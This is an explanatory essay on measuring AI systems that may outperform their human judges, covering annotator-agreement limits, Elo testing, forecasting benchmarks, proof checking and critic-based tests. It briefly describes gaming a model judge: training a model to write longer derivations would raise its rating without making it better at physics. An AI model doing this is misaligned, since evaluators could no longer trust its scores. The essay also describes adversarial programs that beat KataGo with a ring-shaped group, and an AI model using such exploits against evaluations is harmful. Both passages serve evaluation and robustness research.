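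Both assumptions held. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the color questions, and on 85.0% of those that another worker got right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. Both models were always right when the workers' pooled color label was wrong. When the pooled shape label was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These last figures probably come from only 19 images, since 17/19 and 11/19 match those percentages.

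As the theory predicts, the upper limits stayed above the workers' average accuracy, and the lower limits stayed below the models' true accuracy and moved closer to it as more workers voted. The stronger model's lower limit exceeded the workers' upper limit once more than four workers had voted on colors, or more than six on shapes.

### Results on language tests

The team then applied the method to published results from two language tests with no independent answer key. In SST-2, a model labels the opinion in a text as positive or negative. In SNLI, it labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The models tested date from 2018 to 2020 and are far weaker than current ones.

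| Test and model | Model's lower limit | Annotators' upper limit | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, SemBERT | 91.9% | 87.9% | 99.99% |
| SNLI, OpenAI's first GPT | 89.9% | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| SST-2, StructBERT | 97.1% | 93.9% | 62.1% |
| SST-2, BERT-large | 94.9% | 93.9% | none |

On a version of the sentiment test with five possible answers, the best model's lower limit was 59.1% and the annotators' upper limit was 66.0%, so the method could not certify that the model was better than the annotators. The model may still have been better, because the limits can be too loose to show a true difference.

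The confidence score is the guaranteed minimum probability that sampling error has not caused a false certification. It is very conservative because it uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of the data. StructBERT's confidence score is only 62.1%, even though it exceeds the annotators' limit by 3.2 points, which is more than five ordinary standard errors.

The annotators' limits in the table are approximations. The limit that Xu and colleagues prove counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises it to 90.4% for SNLI and 96.0% for SST-2. With those limits, SemBERT's confidence score falls to about 71% and StructBERT no longer has one. The approximation is still reasonable, because it is also a valid limit if all annotators are equally accurate. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, it could be too low by 0.1 points on SNLI and 0.3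 on SST-2. Even against the proven limit, StructBERT leads by more than two ordinary standard errors, so sampling error is a smaller concern than the assumption about shared mistakes.

### When a model learns the annotators' mistakes

A model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' misconceptions. Suppose the pooled labels in SNLI were wrong on 10% of questions, and SemBERT repeated the wrong answer on 70% of those and gave the right one on 20%. SemBERT's true accuracy would be 91.9 − 7 + 2, or 86.9%, five points below its supposed lower limit. The method could then no longer be used to certify SemBERT as better than the average annotator.

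More annotators wouldn't help, because they would share the misconception. The pooled label would stay wrong, and the model would keep getting credit for matching it.

The tests with colors and shapes don't show how common this is, because the models in them apparently learned from the program's labels and so had no human mistakes to copy. In the study of label errors by Northcutt and colleagues, larger models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, which gives some reason for concern.

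A model trained to imitate annotators can still outperform the average annotator. Xu and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which a model trained to copy experts' predictions outperformed the experts. Annotators make many mistakes that others don't share, and a model that learns from many annotators can average these out, much as a majority vote does, but it keeps the mistakes they share. A model that only imitates could therefore be better than the average annotator but no better than the panel.

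Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check both assumptions. As in the physics audit, reviewing only the model's apparent failures would not be enough, because the mistakes SemBERT shares with the pooled label are among the 92% of SNLI questions where the two agree. Reviewers would also need a source more accurate than the annotators, which may not exist for the tasks where the method would be most useful.

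### Better than which people

The method compares a model with the average annotator, which can be a low standard. In the shape task, the average worker was right 54.2% of the time, but the majority of ten was probably right about 81% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy would be superhuman compared with the average worker but worse than the majority of ten. It might also be worse than the best individual worker.

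In *Position*, a paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that studies need to choose and report their human comparison groups more rigorously before their results can support claims of superhuman performance. The upper limit could in principle apply to specialists instead of crowd workers. If specialists agree with each other on 95% of questions, they are right at most 97.5% of the time on average, and a model would have to match their pooled label more often than that to pass. A flawless model matches the pooled label only when the label is right, so it could pass only if the label were more than 97.5% accurate.

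A panel can also produce labels accurate enough to certify a fixed performance level of 99%, even if no member is that accurate, but only if the members share misconceptions on less than 1% of the questions.

### Looking for contradictions

Testers can avoid human labels by comparing a model's answers with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for answers that break a rule people can understand, even if people can't tell which answer is right. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time. A record can only improve, so some of those forecasts had to be wrong.

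Checking a system for consistency resembles rotating a mirror and measuring it again. Equivalent chess positions have the same correct evaluation, so any difference between an engine's evaluations of them must come from the engine. If a system contradicts itself on 4% of such pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 2% of all its answers are wrong and its accuracy is at most 98%.

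Consistency checks can therefore disprove a claim of 99% accuracy without an expert who knows the right answers, but they can't confirm it, because a system that makes the same mistake on both versions of a question will pass.

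## Measuring by contest and by outcome

When two chess programs play each other, the rules decide who won, and nobody has to understand the moves. Events settle a forecast in the same way, and a patient's later health can settle a diagnosis. Evaluators can therefore rank systems that are far more capable than any human judge if they can stage a contest or wait for an outcome. Sampling error remains, and it matters most when the systems are close in ability.

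### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which began in human chess, give each player a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A 100-point rating lead means an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

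A 5-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 50.7%. Without draws, the score of a single game between such close players has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 95% margin of error after n games is 0.98/√n. Reducing that margin to the 0.7 percentage points between the expected score and 50% takes about 18,600 games. Even then, a player who is 5 points better has only an even chance of showing a significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 38,000 games.

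### How developers test chess engines

A change to a strong engine may be worth only a few points, and detecting so small a gain takes many games. Developers can reduce the number with a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the results are clear enough. The online guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives an example that tests whether a new version is 5 points stronger than the old one or no stronger, with a 5% chance of error either way. The software calculates how many times more likely the results are if the new version is 5 points stronger than if the two are equal. It accepts the change when this ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Without draws, the test takes about 26,000 games on average if the true difference is 0 or 5 points, compared with about 52,000 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

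According to Fishtest's *Creating my first test*, developers of the open-source engine Stockfish run such tests at short and long time limits and measure the gain in Elo points separately. That measurement requires new games because a change that has just passed a test was probably a little lucky.

Draws are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the stronger of two engines wins 55% of the games that have a winner. Its lead exceeds the margin of error after about 380 games if there are no draws, but after about 3,800 if 90% of games are drawn. In the forum discussion *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), one participant quotes a rating list with Stockfish at 3816, plus or minus 17, and its rival Torch at 3802, plus or minus 14. About three quarters of their games were draws. The list also gives a 97.3% likelihood that Stockfish is stronger, so another participant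 goes too far in concluding that testing from balanced positions is pointless, though it does take many games to learn so little.

Engine testers now often start from openings that give White a clear advantage, such as the sets Stefan Pohl Computer Chess publishes. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, and an engine that wins with White and draws with Black wins the pair. If the advantage is too large, both engines win with White and the pair is tied. Pohl advises testers to choose a smaller advantage if draws fall below 45%, because the measured differences between engines would otherwise shrink. The best openings lie near the border between a win and a draw, just as a test item gives the most information when a system has an even chance of solving it.

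A 20,000-game test of a Stockfish version on NextChessMove shows the benefit of pairing. The new version scored 64.8%, a lead of 106 Elo points. The margin of error would be about 3.5 points if the games were independent, but it is only 2.1 when calculated from pairs, because the advantage of each opening largely cancels. The same precision would take about 54,000 independent games.

The site also counts each pair as one contest. The new version won 6,154 pairs, lost 312 and tied 3,534, which gives a lead of 232 Elo points from the same games. Both figures are correct. An Elo difference depends on the openings, the time limit and the counting rule, so readers need to know all three before comparing one difference with another.

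### What a rating leaves out

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 200 points to every player in a pool would leave every prediction within it unchanged, so the same rating can come to represent different strengths in two pools whose members never play each other. If newcomers join with too many points and lose them to established players, the latter's ratings rise although nobody has improved. In the forum thread *this is the same stockfish we have here?*, a chess player points out that no formula converts an older Stockfish's rating of 3445 on a list of engines into a human rating.

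A contest also can't show that 99% of a player's moves are correct, because it doesn't compare moves with the correct ones, so even the winner may be far from perfect.

A good record against the usual opponents also doesn't guarantee a good record against unusual ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The Elo formula would put them about 600 points above KataGo, yet they did not play Go well. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. In the best-known method, KataGo forms a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that the group is in danger.

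KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also built their own defended program over nine rounds, with an attacker and a defender improving in turn. The table shows how often an adversary won. The middle column gives the number of lines of play KataGo simulated before each move; about 64 are enough for superhuman strength.

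| Defending program | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply, but did not make the program safe. The program with nine rounds of defense lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker beat it 81% of the time after using less than 5% of the defense's computing power. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, in variations that people find easy to handle. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either.

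Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does. If so, more games among similar programs would have narrowed the error bar on KataGo's rating without exposing the weakness.

### How many events separate two forecasters

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

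(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimates. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. The second term comes from the event's unpredictability, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it.

That unpredictability makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 80%, and the other is always off by d, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second forecaster's score is worse by d² on average, but the difference on each question varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.8d. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, telling them apart takes about 5/d² questions, even when both answer the same ones.

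| Second forecaster's usual miss | Difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 130 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 500 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 12,600 |

Real forecasters all make mistakes, so separating them usually takes more questions. If two forecasters typically disagree by 20 points and their scores differ by 0.017, it takes about 700 questions.

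Testers can't always add more events. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast every match of the tournament. This produced 416 forecasts but only 104 results, because all four forecasts for a match depend on the same result. The models made nearly the same predictions but differed in calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred.

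### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In early results reported by *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public had 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 on prediction-market questions when they could see the crowd's forecast, and 0.136 when they couldn't. Some of the models' accuracy therefore came from the crowd, which can't be seen from a score based on outcomes alone.

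The Forecasting Research Institute later put the gap between AI models and superforecasters at 0.017 on difficulty-adjusted scores, or about a year of AI progress. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it predicted parity by November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably happened. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two groups answered different questions and the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The confidence intervals also overlap substantially, and the institute considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

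The superforecasters' score comes from only 57 market questions and 521 questions generated from databases, according to *The copier line*, and each group counts for half the score. By the formula above, 57 questions could separate a perfect forecaster only from one who is usually off by about 30 points. So when *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described its system's results on this test as "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters, that was a weaker claim than "equal". The same system trailed the market consensus on a harder set of questions.

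Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, argues that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases and don't resemble the geopolitical problems its clients bring. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, because performance on resolved questions is good evidence only about performance on similar ones.

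*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Their measured lead roughly doubled between two quarters, from 8.9 points to 17.7, but each figure had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the change could easily have been noise. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

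That September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI system had won. With hundreds of entrants, luck plays a large part in who comes first, and taking three of the top five places would be less impressive if many of the entrants were AI systems. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. Together, the results make a large human lead on ordinary forecasting questions unlikely, but they can't show whether humans or AI systems are slightly better.

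### False alarms that later prove to be cancer

In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues in Norway (2026) partly tested whether real systems can find tumors that doctors can't see, as Manheim's imaginary cancer detector does. They ran two AI models on about 130,000 stored breast scans. In 281 women, screening had found a cancer after two earlier screenings had found none. One model placed 43 of these women in its riskiest tenth at both earlier screenings, and the other placed 47 there.

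On scans from four years before diagnosis, the models marked the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of those cases. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer had appeared then reviewed the correctly marked scans and saw nothing, or nothing specific, in 89% of them. Those marks would have counted as false alarms under an answer key based on radiologists' readings.

However, the correct marks cover only about a tenth of the 281 cancers. The sample also includes only women who developed cancer, so it can't show how often the models mark healthy tissue. Each model's riskiest tenth contains about 13,000 scans, while screening found only 749 cancers, so most high-scoring scans were not followed by a detected cancer. Even a mark in the right place doesn't prove that a tumor was already there, since the model may have marked tissue where one was likely to develop.

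The same uncertainty affects human false alarms, in which a scan looks suspicious but further examination finds no cancer. Radiology Business' *Women with false-positive mammography results face increased risk of subsequent breast cancer* describes a Swedish study that followed 45,213 women after such a result. Within 20 years, 11.3% had breast cancer, compared with 7.3% of similar women without a false alarm. *Risk for Breast Cancer Examined After False-Positive Mammogram* reports that the later cancers were more common on the side that had looked suspicious and in the first four years, which suggests that doctors had missed some of them. But *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer among Women* cites earlier research in which missed cancers could not explain all of the extra risk. Even if missed cancers explained all of it, only about four in 100 of the Swedish false alarms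 would have been real disease.

A fairer test follows everyone, whatever the model's result. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, counted cancers found at the original screening, before the next one, and at the next one two years later. Follow-up can also show a system's failures. In women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found that the tool had marked the right spot for only 3 of 18 cancers that emerged within a year of a clear screening.

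### Delay and the effects of acting

A four-year wait is too long for a developer who replaces a model every few months. Medical researchers avoid the wait by running new models on old scans. Testing a language model's forecasts on past events is riskier, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. ForecastBench uses future events instead and needs about 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

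Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence for it. If a forecaster warns that a bank will fail and the regulator rescues it, an accurate warning gets a bad score. If a surgeon removes suspicious tissue, nobody will see whether it would have become dangerous. A false alarm also changes who comes back for follow-up. AuntMinnie's *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results* reports that 76.9% of women returned for screening after a clear result, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to a biopsy recommendation. Cancers among the women who stay away may take longer to appear in the records.

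Testers can avoid these problems by recording predictions without acting on them, but withholding a warning about cancer is hard to justify. They can also run the model on old scans, because no doctor saw the model's marks at the time.

Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they acted, and an ordinary forecasting record doesn't show this. A forecast about the economy after one party wins an election can be scored only if that party wins. Even then, the result doesn't show what would have happened if the other party had won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

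### Comparing correct answers on saturated tests

Where no contest or outcome is available, testers may still learn something from how systems solve items they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested this on past models. For each half-year, the team called an item saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. A language model judge then compared two correct solutions to the same saturated item, including the models' reasoning and tool use, and picked the one from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders.

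The team turned these verdicts into ability estimates in much the same way as Elo turns wins into ratings:

ln(wins/losses) = k × difference in ability

Here k is the judge's sensitivity, which the team measured on older models of known ability. If k is 0.5 and the judge prefers a new model to an old one 73% of the time, the log odds are 1 and the new model's estimated ability is 2 units higher. As with Youden's J, dividing by a small k magnifies errors.

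The team compared the estimates with the models' abilities on the harder, unsaturated items. Across 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Asking the judge to rate one solution at a time gave an error of 1.01. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next, and a simple trend line might have done better. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

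It also shrank when the team used a stricter definition of saturation. Under the original rule, some weaker models still failed items that counted as saturated. The table shows the judge's error as a share of the baseline's error.

| Models that must solve an item | All four fields | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest older models | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Eight strongest older models | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
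| Every older and newer model | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.19 |

Under the strictest definition of saturation, the method did about a fifth better than the baseline in mathematics and worse in science, though the science estimate is very uncertain. Part of the change comes from the target itself, because items that leave the saturated set join the harder set used to measure ability, and the new models' abilities then lie closer to those of the older ones. Still, the strictest definition comes closest to a test whose scores no longer distinguish anyone, so its results are the better guide to how the method would work on such a test. In coding, the solutions remained informative, probably because models can write working programs in very different ways.

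### What the judge's own ability contributes

The judges were usually older and weaker than the models they compared, yet their error did not grow as the new models improved further on the old ones. One reason is that the answers have already been checked against a key, so the judge only has to detect features that more capable models tend to show.

In one physics example, two models correctly answered a question about a quantum system, one from memory and the other with a derivation. The judge preferred the answer with the derivation whichever it saw first, and that answer did come from the stronger model. But the derivation wrongly gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2, and the judge never mentioned the error. It had rewarded the presence of a derivation rather than its correctness. A developer could probably raise a model's rating by training it to write longer derivations, without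 making it any better at physics.

Such features can also stop indicating ability by accident. When the first widely available reasoning models appeared in early 2025, judges from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning reduced the squared error by only about half. In science, using reference models and judges from 2023 to assess models from early 2026 raised the error from 0.25 to 10.39.

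A more capable judge might notice the false statement, but the study can't show how much that would help, because the team compared only the three strongest older models as judges. These were fairly close in ability, and the team found similar errors for all three. Removing the strongest models from the reference set worsened the results much more than removing the weakest did. For this method, recent models of known ability to calibrate against may matter more than a judge that can follow every step, and testers can measure those models' abilities only on items that are still hard enough.

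## Tasks where checking is easier than doing

A judge who can't perform a task may still be able to check the result. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. If the factors are primes with hundreds of digits each, an ordinary computer can't find them in a reasonable time by any known method, but it can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

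A weaker judge is good enough when it makes errors in checking less often than the system makes errors in doing the task. Suppose a system factors 100,000 numbers and gets 100 wrong, and a clerk who checks the answers by multiplying the factors back together makes 10 mistakes. Her mistakes can change the measured score by at most 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the system's failure rate. She couldn't factor the numbers herself, but the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to her because it covers only judges no more accurate than the system.

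Often only part of an answer is easy to check. A delivery company can add up the distances to confirm that a route reaches every customer in under 500 km, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the route. The table lists tasks roughly in order of how much of the answer a weaker judge can check.

| Task | What a weaker judge can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
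| Factoring | Whether the factors give the number | Almost nothing |
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Software | Whether the program works on the tested inputs | Whether it works on the others |
| Written proof | Whether a particular alleged error is real | Errors that nobody alleges |
| Forecasting, before the event | Whether the forecasts contradict each other | Whether they are accurate |
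| Strategy | The facts and arithmetic in a plan | Whether the plan is a good one |

### What a proof checker can verify

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Because the check is mechanical, it is no less accurate on a proof of a million lines than on a short one. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), if a file passes, the proof proves the statement as formalized in Lean, given the definitions and axioms in use. Someone who can't follow the proof therefore has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter.

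Formal statements can still be wrong. If one accidentally assumes that some whole number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Such mistakes are common even in careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 of the journal's theorems. The researchers wrote and reviewed a formal version of each, then had two AI models search for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 (22%), which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections, or about one for every seven statements.

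The kernel thus checks proofs almost perfectly, but some of the statements it checks them against are wrong, and the share of wrong statements limits what even a perfect score can certify. Some projects therefore check the statements separately. On Lean's public leaderboard, reviewers vet each new problem and software verifies the solutions. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each formal statement to the original in the source paper, so that the source paper's author can confirm that they match.

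### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. The model had formalized every argument in an earlier, much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

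A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one withdrawn paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing OpenAI, credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and a formalization rate of 42%, and added that some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

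The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in that first round make up 2.4% of the total. This is a minimum for the share with errors, because experts had examined few of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the larger part of the release, which Lean had not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

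A result counted as formalized may also be only partly formalized. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, found in its first pass that one family had a formal statement only for the symmetric case of its result. In another family, four of nine manuscripts had Lean files, which covered supporting lemmas.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even a correct formal proof of the right statement doesn't show that the written proof is sound. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, although the user's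 argument was wrong.

Bastounis and his coauthors found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and his coauthors do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that he believes the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

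If testers want to know whether the model solved the problem, a formal proof of the right statement is enough. They have to check separately whether its written explanations are reliable. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but this worst-case result doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Without a formal version, people have to check everything themselves. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. On the same day, the company announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers.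 It published that proof immediately, with a Lean version, and three complexity theorists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis, are coordinating the review, according to Inc. Russia.

### Software tests check only the cases they contain

A computer can also check the results of software tests, but these tests cover far less. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so programmers test only a tiny fraction. If a program passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. It could still fail every time on some rare input, such as an empty file or a date in a leap year, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

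The output of some programs is as easy to check as a factorization. A few lines of code can confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original. For most programs, somebody has to decide what the right output is, and the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified show how often people get this wrong. If a test is correct, failing it proves that the program has a mistake, but a program can pass just by storing the expected answers.

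Programmers can instead prove that a program meets its specification on every input. The proof covers inputs that were never tested, but people still have to check the specification itself, as they do with a theorem's statement.

### Asking critics for one specific error

Most AI answers are neither formal proofs nor programs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level mathematics written in ordinary language is hard to establish without expert review. But an expert who can't vouch for a 50-page proof can often decide whether page 31 contains a particular mistake.

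*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this difference. One model writes a question and its own answer. A second model, the one being tested, can object that the question is ambiguous or that the first model's answer is wrong. If the objection holds, the question is discarded. Otherwise the second model submits an answer, and the first model must either accept it or name a specific error and give evidence, such as a counterexample. The two models can debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science rule on that one claim. An answer counts as correct if no claim against it survives.

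The experiment used eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, which gave 2,464 pairs of questions and answers. The question passed its check in 1,897 of these pairs. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and challenged 618, and in the remaining 78 cases the answering model gave no answer. The panels settled almost all of the challenges, so people had to rule on only 61 claims, including 17 about the questions. Including the preliminary rounds, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

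The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. This is less impressive than it sounds because the eight models fall into a strong half, with competition scores of about 80% to 98%, and a weak half, with scores of about 1% to 28%. A ranking that put every strong model above every weak one but was otherwise random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The test clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but these correlations provide little evidence about whether it can rank the strong ones.

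GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest model at answering the questions, but as a judge it agreed with the human verdict on 57 of the 61 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed on 55. The condition predicts this if judging one alleged error is much easier than solving the problem. However, the human judges were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts were not fully independent. The rules also said that a concession by the defending model confirmed the claim, so a weak judge may sometimes only have had to recognize that the defender had conceded. Marro and colleagues also found that replacing the human judges with any one of the models left the ranking almost unchanged, but there were so few human verdicts that it could hardly have changed much.

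### Errors that no critic finds

Of the 1,226 answers that counted as correct, 1,201 counted because the question's author raised no objection. If the author missed a mistake, or had made the same one in its own answer, nobody else looked for it.

If a system's true accuracy is a, critics find a share r of its wrong answers, and no right answer is rejected, its measured score is

score = 1 − r(1 − a)

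A system that is right 90% of the time scores 91% if critics find nine in ten of its mistakes. A worse system, right only 85% of the time, scores 94% if its mistakes are subtle enough that critics find just four in ten. Even a score of 100% is uninformative unless testers know that the share of mistakes critics find is well above zero. They could estimate this share by planting known mistakes in good answers, but a strong system's own mistakes may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

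When the four strongest models in the experiment answered one another's questions, they lost only 19 of 528 cases. They may have been right almost every time, or the critics may have missed many of their errors, and we can't tell which from the results. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and note that future critics may refute answers that current ones cannot.

There is some evidence that model critics share blind spots, as model judges do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. A specialized checking tool, OSVerify, then found one, although it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. If each round had had an independent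 one-in-five chance of catching the mistake, all twelve would have missed it only 7% of the time. The case was chosen to show what OSVerify can do, so it can't be used to estimate how often twelve clean reviews are wrong.

### Debate and other help for the judge

The exchange between author and defender in that test borrows from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. They suggested training AI systems through debates that a human judge decides, where one side's win is the other's loss. They hoped each side would point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so that the judge could concentrate on it.

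Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and a judge misjudges each one independently 1% of the time. Her chance of judging all of them correctly is about 0.004%. If a debater directs her to the one step in dispute, she is right 99% of the time. This brings the task within her resolution, even though she is no better at judging each step.

The judge still depends on the debaters to find errors. If they find 90% of wrong answers and the judge upholds 95% of their valid criticisms, 14.5% of wrong answers are still accepted. A perfect judge would reduce this only to 10%, so better debaters would help more than a better judge.

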